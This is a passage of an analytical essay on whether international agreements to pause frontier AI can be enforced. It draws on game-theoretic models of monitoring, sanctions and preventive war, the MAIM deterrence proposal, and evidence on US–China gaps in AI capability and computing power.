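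Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, reducing the risk of catastrophe by about a third in Gan's simulation of a three-year pause. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes a breach less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months. Verifying the research would add to monitoring costs, but there is still a net gain as long as total monitoring costs rise by less than 27%.

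An agreement between more closely matched rivals stays enforceable for less time. The follower in the main example depends heavily on copying, which slows down as it approaches a stationary leader. A follower that is also six months behind, but has the leader's computing power and doesn't depend on copying, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this rival could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

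If the parties are exactly equal, any secret progress immediately puts the defector ahead, so the model needs a different definition of a successful breach. If a breach succeeds only once the defector has made as much progress as full-speed development would make in its first 12 months, the agreement is supportable until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the agreement is never supportable.

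### The threat to race must be credible

A follower has reason to fear detection only if it expects the leader to restart development. In the main example, the leader would restart, because restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. By restarting, the leader regains half of the control, which outweighs the extra development costs and the increase in catastrophe risk from 20% to 40%.

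Those percentages are meant to describe the risks as governments might see them. Gan's own simulations of the scenario give a race an 80% risk of catastrophe, and at that level the threat fails. Let p_race be the risk if both countries advance and p_lone the risk if only the defector does. With the same values for survival, control and costs, the leader's options are worth:

```
restart:   3·(1 − p_race) − 0.8
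wait:      (1 − p_lone) − 0.2
```

A race is at least as risky as a lone breach, so restarting can be better only if 2(1 − p_race) is above 0.6, meaning p_race is below 70%. If p_race is above 70%, a leader that discovers a breach will prefer to let the follower win, and no amount of monitoring will deter a follower that knows this.

Safety research during the pause slowly makes a later race more survivable. In Gan's calculation, this makes the threat to restart credible after 6.1 months, and the threat can then support the agreement until month 10.4. The two countries would need some other reason to keep the agreement for the first six months.

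Safer technology doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less. The agreement could be sustained only until month 0.1 at the original monitoring cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

Plan A includes a harsher sanction called mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build most of its data centres in Mongolia and China would build most of its in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. A country that discovered a breach could destroy the defector's data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. By then the defector might also have copied its best models elsewhere. The sanction would harm the defector much more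 than a return to racing would, but it would also do so much harm to the country imposing it that the threat might be less credible.

### How much weight the date can bear

The estimate that the agreement stays enforceable until month 18.9 depends on payoffs that Gan chose as illustrations, and he writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, mutual restraint is worth 3.4, a successful breach 4.8 and a race 1.6. The critical window then rises to 8.6 months, and the agreement stops being enforceable at about month 12. If control is worth 3, that happens at about month 30. Doubling the assumed length of full-speed development, from 18 months to 36, moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The model supports the claim that the response window shrinks much better than it supports any particular date.

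More basically, a successful breach might not gain the follower anything. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen systems within a year. But it then has nobody left to copy, and at equal capability its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. Even if the leader notices nothing and restarts on schedule at month 36, it still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, before the follower does. If all that matters is who finishes first, this follower has no reason to cheat, so the payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a military or political advantage.

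Gan also assumes the follower can run its entire normal research programme in secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, cites an estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's computing power. If China had 20% of the total, as Forethought says it would under Plan A by 2040, the project would be using 2.5% of China's supply. By Gan's square-root rule, China's own research would then run at about a sixth of normal speed. With that speed in his equation for the follower, and diffusion unchanged, the catch-up time is about 22 months at the start of the pause and 14 months two years later. Both are far longer than the critical window.

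But small projects are harder to find, so finding them at the same rate would probably cost more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how to enforce international AI agreements, identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the task most likely to fail as dangerous training runs require less computing capacity.

Better algorithms would also shorten the time an agreement stays enforceable, and the pause in Gan's model does not cover them. In the main example, computing power grows fourfold a year. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, this would be equivalent to twelvefold growth, or a doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the case in which computing power doubles every three months and the agreement stops being enforceable at month 10.9. A pause that also restricted research should slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows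 by how much.

Other simplifications in the model could make the date earlier or later. Inspectors never raise false alarms, and each country decides only once, with no chance to renegotiate. Repeated renewals might help, since a country that values future cooperation has more to lose from cheating. Even when the agreement could hold, both countries might race if each expects the other to.

An agreement may fail politically before it becomes unenforceable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Its author estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force its end.

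### Could a five-year pause last?

Plan A would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example remains supportable. But computing power would grow much more slowly under the plan during the pause. Forethought quotes a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or 26% to 100%, compared with 300% in Gan's model. If growth is in the middle of that range and everything else is unchanged, Gan's equation for the follower gives a closing date of about month 65, just after the pause is due to end.

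This is probably too optimistic, because Plan A would also make the rivals more evenly matched. China would have more than half as much computing power as the US by 2040, and developers everywhere would publish their algorithms. If the two countries were equal, and a breach needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to succeed, then with the same slow growth the agreement would stop being enforceable after about two and a half years.

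Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, catch-up time would then stay constant during a full pause, so the time left to enforce the agreement would stop shrinking. Plan A makes the opposite choice. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak to covert projects, and that plentiful computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought accepts these advantages but points out that a country can add chips later much more easily than it can bring itself to destroy them.

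Another option is to base the limit on how long it would take to break out. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal, takes this idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It suggests allowing only AI systems from which a well-resourced team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The wide margin is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

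Under such a rule, the permitted level of capability would have to fall as chips accumulated or better algorithms leaked. The proposal provides for this by letting the supervising authority order countries to destroy their most capable models. Each reduction would preserve time to respond, but it would also require complying countries to give up systems they already use, and a government willing to freeze its AI might not be willing to do that.

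## Will enforcers act before the window closes?

An enforcer that expects to become much weaker soon has a strong reason to act early, because a growing defector cannot commit to treating it well later. Many enforcers still wait, because they doubt the danger or hope that someone else will act. They may therefore not impose sanctions before the window closes, and an enforcer that delays may resort to measures far more dangerous than sanctions.

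Most of the theory concerns *preventive war*, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Sanctions usually require much less sacrifice than war, but the reasoning applies to any action that requires sacrifice and that an enforcer can take now or put off.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Wars are puzzling because they destroy things the two sides could have shared. Suppose a challenger has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory, and fighting would destroy 20% of its value. The challenger can expect 48% of the original value from a war, and the defender 32%. If the defender hands over 48% peacefully, it keeps 52%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in this simple bargain a state that knows its opponent's strength always does better to concede enough to avoid a war, however much that is.

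In a 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon gave three reasons why such deals fail. States may misjudge each other, the stakes may be impossible to divide, or a state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are also a commitment problem, since states could hold a lottery for them if they could trust each other to honour the result.

Promises are hardest to make credible when power is shifting. A growing defector has to offer its enforcer enough concessions to avoid sanctions while the enforcer is still strong. But it can deliver only some of them now, and by the time the rest are due, it may be strong enough to refuse.

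In a two-period example, an enforcer and a defector divide one unit of benefit today and another tomorrow. If the enforcer uses force today, it loses 0.1 in doing so but secures 0.7 of the benefit in each period, for a total of 1.3. If it waits, it can receive at most the whole unit today. Tomorrow it could secure only 0.3 by force, or 0.2 after the same loss, so a defector that dictates tomorrow's terms will offer it just 0.2. Waiting then yields at most 1.2, so the enforcer acts now. If the enforcer could still secure 0.5 by force tomorrow, waiting could yield 1.4, and it would do better to wait.

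However, the defector may not be able to dictate terms. If conflict also reduces the defector's payoff by 0.1, it could secure only 0.6 by force in the original example, and an enforcer with all the bargaining power could keep the other 0.4.

| Share the enforcer could secure by force tomorrow | Most it can get by waiting, if the defector sets tomorrow's terms | Most it can get by waiting, if the enforcer sets them | Acting now | Result |
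|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | a deal is possible |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | the enforcer acts now |

Powell's general condition identifies cases like the last row, in which no credible offer is enough. Let M_E and M_D be what the enforcer and the defector could each secure by force over all remaining periods. Let δ be the weight they put on the next period compared with this one, and let V = 1/(1 − δ) be the value of one unit of benefit in every period forever. The defector can give up everything today. From tomorrow on, it can credibly promise only what is left after taking what it could secure by force. The enforcer therefore prefers to act if

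```
M_E(today) > 1 + δ·[V − M_D(tomorrow)]
```

Since V = 1 + δV, this rearranges to

```
δ·M_D(tomorrow) − M_D(today) > V − [M_D(today) + M_E(today)]
```

The left side measures how fast the defector's power is growing, and the right side measures how much conflict would waste. In the last row of the table, what the defector could secure rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while conflict would waste 0.2.

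If the winner of a war takes everything and both sides are patient, war is certain when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of all benefits that the war would destroy and Δ is a one-time rise in the defector's chance of winning. If war would destroy 10% of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 25%, the rise has to exceed 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift in power is large enough. The less an action destroys, the smaller the shift needed to make it worthwhile, so enforcers should be more willing to sanction than to fight.

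### Shifts that are slow, chosen or hidden

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose a defector's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70% over eight years, by 5 points a year. War would destroy 10% of the benefits, and both sides discount the future by 5% a year. No single year's shift meets Powell's condition. But a lasting peace has to give the defector at least as much as it would get by waiting eight years and then fighting, which is worth 42% of all future benefits today. That leaves at most 58% for the enforcer, which could get 63% by fighting now. If the enforcer's decline were still some years away, it could collect concessions first and fight later.

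These models take growth as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

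AI development fits this account better than one of natural economic growth, since a company or government decides whether to build a data centre or skip a safety test. Because these are choices, an enforcer might never have to carry out a credible threat. But some choices, such as adopting a better training method, are hard for outsiders to see.

A rising state that wants to avoid war can also give up some of its future strength. In the two-period model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), war never occurs, however large the expected shift in power, if the two sides can bargain freely over the sources of military power as well as the disputed territory. In the example above, the defector would have to limit its growth just enough that the enforcer could secure 0.4 tomorrow.

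Chadefaux gives historical examples of such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, whose navy was growing fast enough to alarm Britain, agreed to scrap ships, including some still under construction. In 1951, the European Coal and Steel Community put two industries essential to war under a common authority with the power to monitor and fine. Germany's economy could keep growing, but France would have early warning if Germany started to rearm. Limits on AI chips might work similarly if they left most uses of AI alone.

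Two of Chadefaux's exceptions are a problem for AI. First, some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, cannot be given up in small pieces, and others, such as knowledge, cannot be handed over at all. Second, growth may be what the rising side wants. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours, and an AI company that skips safety work to win customers would be just as reluctant to turn them away.

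### Sanctions as a way to buy time

If the rising side won't limit itself, an enforcer may be able to slow it down. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a model to show that sanctions can smooth out a shift in power that would otherwise lead to war. They also discuss two cases in which states imposed sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. Such sanctions may work even if the target never changes its policy, because their purpose is to preserve the existing balance of power.

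In the two-period example, a sanction that let the enforcer secure 0.5 tomorrow instead of 0.3 would raise the value of waiting from 1.2 to 1.4. The sanction would be worth using if it reduced the enforcer's payoff by less than 0.1, because acting now yields 1.3. Similarly, in the growth model, slowing a defector gave the enforcer much more time than a heavier fixed penalty did.

According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, which summarises McCormack and Pascoe's research, moderate sanctions make war less likely, but weak or overly destructive ones can make it more likely. A weak sanction may barely reduce the shift in power. A very destructive one could give the target its own reason to fight, because it would now be the side losing power quickly. An AI developer about to lose most of its chips might likewise rush to finish a dangerous project while it still could.

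### Reasons to wait

In the two-period example, the enforcer knows that the defector will grow. If the defector instead stayed weak, the enforcer could still secure 0.7 tomorrow, or 0.6 after subtracting 0.1 for enforcement, and waiting would yield 1.6 in total. Acting against a defector that would stay weak loses 0.3, while failing to act against one that will grow loses only 0.1. An enforcer that is unsure should therefore act only if it puts the chance of growth above 75%.

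The bar is that high only if the defector hands over all of today's benefit. If the enforcer could get only 0.8 today by waiting, a mistaken sanction would waste 0.1 and a mistaken delay would lose 0.3, so 25% confidence would be enough. A defector can therefore delay sanctions by offering generous short-term concessions. For example, an AI company might offer regulators early access to its models while still building the advantage that worries them.

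Impatience can also make an enforcer wait. If the whole unit is available today, an enforcer that gives tomorrow less than 80% of the weight it gives today will wait even if it is certain of the danger. A politician who faces an election before the harm arrives may well be that impatient.

Enforcers may also wait for one another. Suppose two enforcers both face the original numbers, and a sanction by either secures 0.7 a period for both. If one acts, it gets 1.3 and the other gets 1.4 without acting. If neither acts, each gets 1.2. If they can't coordinate, each acts half the time in equilibrium, because only then is the other indifferent between acting and waiting. That leaves a 25% chance that neither acts, and with five such enforcers the chance that none acts is 42%. This equilibrium disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to act, which fits Diekmann and Przepiorka's finding that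 groups with one obviously stronger victim punished more thefts.

Sanctions also have to last once they start. Alterman's *Coercive Diplomacy against Iraq, 1990–98* describes how international resolve weakened while Iraqi officials got better at evading the restrictions. By the early 2000s, the sanctions were "visibly fraying". An enforcer that expects its coalition to lose resolve like this has less reason to impose sanctions.

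It is unclear how often declining powers start preventive wars. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. Posen, in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), considers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with preventive logic, and lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as other cases. But a list of wars leaves out the shifts in power that passed peacefully. Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), observed that power shifts had only sometimes led to war and that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Declining democracies had instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength.

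The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 weakens Schweller's claim about democracies. The weapons programmes that the US government feared turned out not to exist, so the invasion also shows how much harm a mistake can do. Some peaceful shifts in power may support the theory, since Chadefaux suggests that states often hold back quietly because they expect others to react. We cannot tell from historical cases alone which enforcers failed to act and which never had to.

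### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by threatening sabotage. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would first disrupt the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence. Unlike the compute destruction in Plan A, MAIM does not require the rivals to sign an agreement first.

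The case for MAIM rests on the commitment problem. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, its rivals could not rely on its promises about how it would use that power, so they would have to act while the project was still vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already used this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue against racing to build superintelligence. They point out that the usual argument for racing assumes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the same assumption gives every rival a reason to attack first. A country could avoid the risk of attack only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought they could still win.

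In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect MAIM to be temporary at best, because better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually let developers move past the current frontier without a large data centre that rivals could attack. The window for enforcement by sabotage would then close even if enforcers had kept every state's project from pulling ahead.

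A temporary sanction is worth less to the enforcer than the lasting one assumed in the two-period example. Suppose acting secures 0.7 today, but the defector recovers completely by tomorrow. After subtracting the 0.1 it loses by acting, the enforcer gets 0.6 today and 0.2 tomorrow, a total of 0.8 rather than the 1.3 from a lasting sanction. It would then do better to wait if the defector offered it more than 0.6 today. States would therefore have less reason to carry out the threat unless they could use the extra time, for example to finish safety research or negotiate an agreement.

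Deterrence also gets riskier as targets become harder to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect valuable AI projects to improve their security, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing their own vulnerabilities. If cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have only missiles left. It might then bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its most advanced system there, and the exchange could become nuclear. Debs and Monteiro describe this situation, in which poor information leads a state to attack a target that may be innocent.

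Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see what the projects were doing and interfere. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in a race led by the US government.

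Watching rivals indefinitely is also expensive. Powell describes how a state might go to war even without a shift in power, because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A government that had to monitor and threaten every large AI project for decades might reach the same conclusion. Monitoring also became too expensive in Gan's model of a pause, before it became ineffective, but the countries went back to racing instead of attacking.

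Despite these objections, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. They note that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot tell whether deterrence or the race is more dangerous. A delay would at least give researchers more time to make AI safe. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states in such a standoff would build AI systems to seek power over their adversaries, which could make those systems harder to control.

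### Can a future leader reassure its rivals?

Instead of limiting its own growth, a rising side could try to show that it won't abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that this is difficult if the rivals are certain the US will gain overwhelming power, because a penalty that looks large now may mean little once a country is much richer and stronger.

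A state cannot show good intentions just by spending money. A peaceful state would pay to avoid a preventive attack, but so would an aggressive one, which has even more to gain from reaching dominance undisturbed. Rivals learn nothing from the payment. A public promise is a little better, since breaking it would damage the state's reputation. But a dominant state might no longer need other states' trust, and its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

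Patell and Guest see more potential in deposits that a state gets back only if it keeps its word. For example, the US could place assets in escrow and lose them if it used its AI against a rival's sovereignty. In the two-period example, the enforcer would need 0.3 tomorrow for waiting to be as good as acting now, but the defector could leave it with only 0.2. A deposit worth more than 0.1 to the defector would make a promise of 0.3 credible. If the defector could leave the enforcer with nothing, the deposit would have to be worth more than 0.3, so a larger shift in power requires a larger deposit. The deposit also has to keep its value to the defector after the shift, which would be hard to arrange.

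A stronger option would be to make abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that always refuse to help dominate another country. Developers do not know how to guarantee that refusal, and rivals would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a system that refused to design weapons might produce research that others could use to build them.

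Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, that the US will achieve it first, or that the US would want to destroy them. Reassurance then only has to reduce rivals' fear enough to keep them from attacking. It may not have to last forever, since rivals that expect to catch up need protection only until they do.

### More enforcement or a more dangerous conflict?

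On the hopeful view, a visible deadline makes enforcement more likely because it gives enforcers a reason to stop waiting for better evidence. A defector that knows this may hold back. In the model in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), states consider future conflicts as well as immediate costs when deciding on sanctions, and those that expect frequent conflict are more willing to impose them. But targets that expect more disputes also have a reason to resist, because anything they concede now may weaken them in the next one.

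The opposing view is that a deadline creates panic. An enforcer that believes its last chance is approaching may act on poor evidence, and a defector that expects this may hide its work or hurry to finish it. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the high end and a study by Burdette and colleagues near the low end. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest doubt that it could, because the leading country would have to be confident of surviving a retaliatory attack. If nuclear weapons still protected the weaker side, the shift in power would be much smaller than the leading country's rivals feared, though their mistaken fear could still start a war.

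Both views can be right at different times. In the growth model's main example, where the strength ratio q doubles every year, fixed sanctions have to begin by year 2.85 to work. Suppose the enforcer can also start an all-out conflict, which it would win with probability 1/(1 + q). Suppose too that conflict would destroy 10% of all benefits and that both sides discount the future by 5% a year. Applying Powell's reasoning several years ahead then gives a period in which no promise by the defector can make lasting peace better for the enforcer than fighting. This period ends around year 4.6, when the defector is about 2.4 times as strong as the enforcer. For about 21 months between these two dates, sanctions would no longer work but the enforcer would still be tempted to fight.

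If conflict would destroy 30% of the benefits, an enforcer would stop being tempted to fight at around year 2, before the deadline for sanctions. The most dangerous enforcer is therefore one that has missed that deadline and thinks a fight would do little damage. Cyberattacks and limited strikes on data centres could easily look like they would do little damage, and Katzke and Futerman warn that a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely for this reason. Whether an attack stayed limited would depend on how the other side responded.

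## Could one country or company really grow that much faster than the rest?

A country that led in AI could perhaps outgrow the rest of the world, but it would probably have to stop others from copying its technology. A single company would find this harder. The growth model's deadline for sanctions exists only if the defector keeps growing faster than its enforcers. In 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. But China has far less computing power, and AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the gap could widen.

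### Growth that speeds itself up

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and under exponential growth a head start never gets bigger in relative terms. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 3% larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers today, but with AGI it could buy chips and robots to do people's work and produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

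In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y, so the amount added each year is proportional to Y squared:

```
dY/dt = kY²

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t) = 1 / [k(T − t)],   where T = 1/(k·Y0)
```

At time T, the formula divides by zero and output becomes infinite. Suppose a follower is on the same path, one year behind. When the leader has T − t years left, the follower has one more, so

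```
leader's output / follower's output = (T − t + 1) / (T − t)
```

| Years left for the leader | Leader's growth rate per year | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Growth gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 9.1 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind, but each year brings more growth than the last. An enforcer that measured the growth gap with four years left, and expected it to stay at 0.05, would predict a ratio of about 1.5 after another 3.9 years, but the formula gives 11. If growth sped up like this, the enforcement window would close earlier than an enforcer would calculate from today's growth gap.

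The formula ends in infinite output, which no real economy could reach. Long before then, limits on energy and raw materials, and the time it takes to build factories, would slow growth. A year's lead would then give little advantage again, and the follower would catch up.

Davidson's argument does not depend on infinite growth, however. In one of his examples, the leader's economy starts out 50% larger, a lead of about 14 years at 3% growth. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large. The fast growth has to last at least 14 years for the ratio to get that high.

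### Trade and copying

Countries that trade draw on each other's resources, so Davidson expects the largest trading bloc, not the largest country, to outgrow the rest. The US produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore first needs more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the US could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 72%. But Britain started from 1% and took four centuries. Davidson also notes that the US and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His rough figures for them add up to 50.5%, so they would fall below half if Australia alone left.

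A leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild supply chains that now cross many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce most of the world's output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. If the leader is a bloc of countries, some might refuse to join, because leaving 49% of the world behind would set a precedent for just over half of the members to later do the same to the rest. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

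Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be diffusion, in which others copy the leader's discoveries. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is known as *distillation*.

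Companies in the leading country would spread the technology themselves, since most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. If a German factory learned from American AI systems how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Its stated policy partly favors such sales, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes technology exports as a route to American dominance.

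Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is the US and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### Would automated research leak less?

Some critics of this argument think copying will matter much less once AI systems do the research. Discoveries can spread when employees change jobs, talk to friends or spy. If AI systems in a data centre made the discoveries, few people would know anything useful to a rival.

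Copying may also be too slow. Suppose a rival needs six months to take a new product apart and reproduce it, which leaves it half a year's progress behind. If research becomes ten times as fast and copying does not, the rival ends up five years behind, measured at the old rate of progress. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, it takes 18 days, and the gap stays at half a year.

Much therefore depends on whether followers have good AI of their own. They might buy it from one of several competing companies in the leading country. A company with a monopoly would have more reason to refuse to sell, especially if it had developed the products that others wanted to copy. It might also sabotage its rivals' projects to keep them from catching up.

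Even a monopolist would need suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it could demand a large share of the leader's profits or wait six months and deal with the second-best developer. The leader might try to replace ASML, but its AI systems would still have to build factories and machines that took ASML and its suppliers many years to develop. The more profit the leader has to share with such companies, the less it would outgrow the rest.

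### Making a temporary lead permanent

If technology eventually stops improving, others will catch up by copying the leader, unless it has used its lead to take something they cannot copy. Davidson's main example is space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources could keep that share even after others had matched its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of the resources, and if it couldn't, expanding into space could only preserve dominance it already had.

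Davidson thinks it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for nine months would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, roughly the speed Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

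He later came to think it more plausible that a company could do this. AI might first improve its own software very rapidly, then design robots that could multiply faster than the first ones. A company is also easier to coordinate than a country, so it would be less likely to make sales that helped rivals copy its technology.

### Are leads in AI widening?

The leads are short when measured in time. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, up from three in an October 2025 analysis by the same research group, Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

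Test scores, however, suggest that the best American and Chinese models are close. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that they were 2.7% apart. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg analysts put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

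These figures come from different tests, and the percentage gap between two models' scores can shrink even when the lag in months does not. If two models score 60 and 50 on a test, the weaker one is 17% behind. If their successors score 97 and 95, the gap is 2%, but the weaker developer may still be as many months behind.

The lag may now be growing. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government and American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to preserve the lead, which would also protect Anthropic from competitors. If these measures work, that will be some evidence that a leader can limit diffusion. They would protect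 the leader's position whether it is an enforcer or a defector.

The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI lists a Google site that had 80,000 in August 2024, so by this measure China is about two years behind.

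Looking at a single site exaggerates the difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips that its companies rent abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Chinese companies could increase their rented capacity from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would require the US to let them keep renting.

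Physical bottlenecks could widen the gap between the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued until early 2028, the largest site would have about 35 times Horinger's capacity instead of 14 times. However, China may build larger sites elsewhere, and the record cannot keep doubling forever.

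Chip production shows why China will struggle to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. But it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost three times Huawei's to nine times, which would cancel much of Huawei's progress.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

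METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that growth might feed on itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. It evidently still expects rivals to learn from what it publishes.

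Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities depend on both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

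```
speed of research = constant × √(labour × computing power)
```

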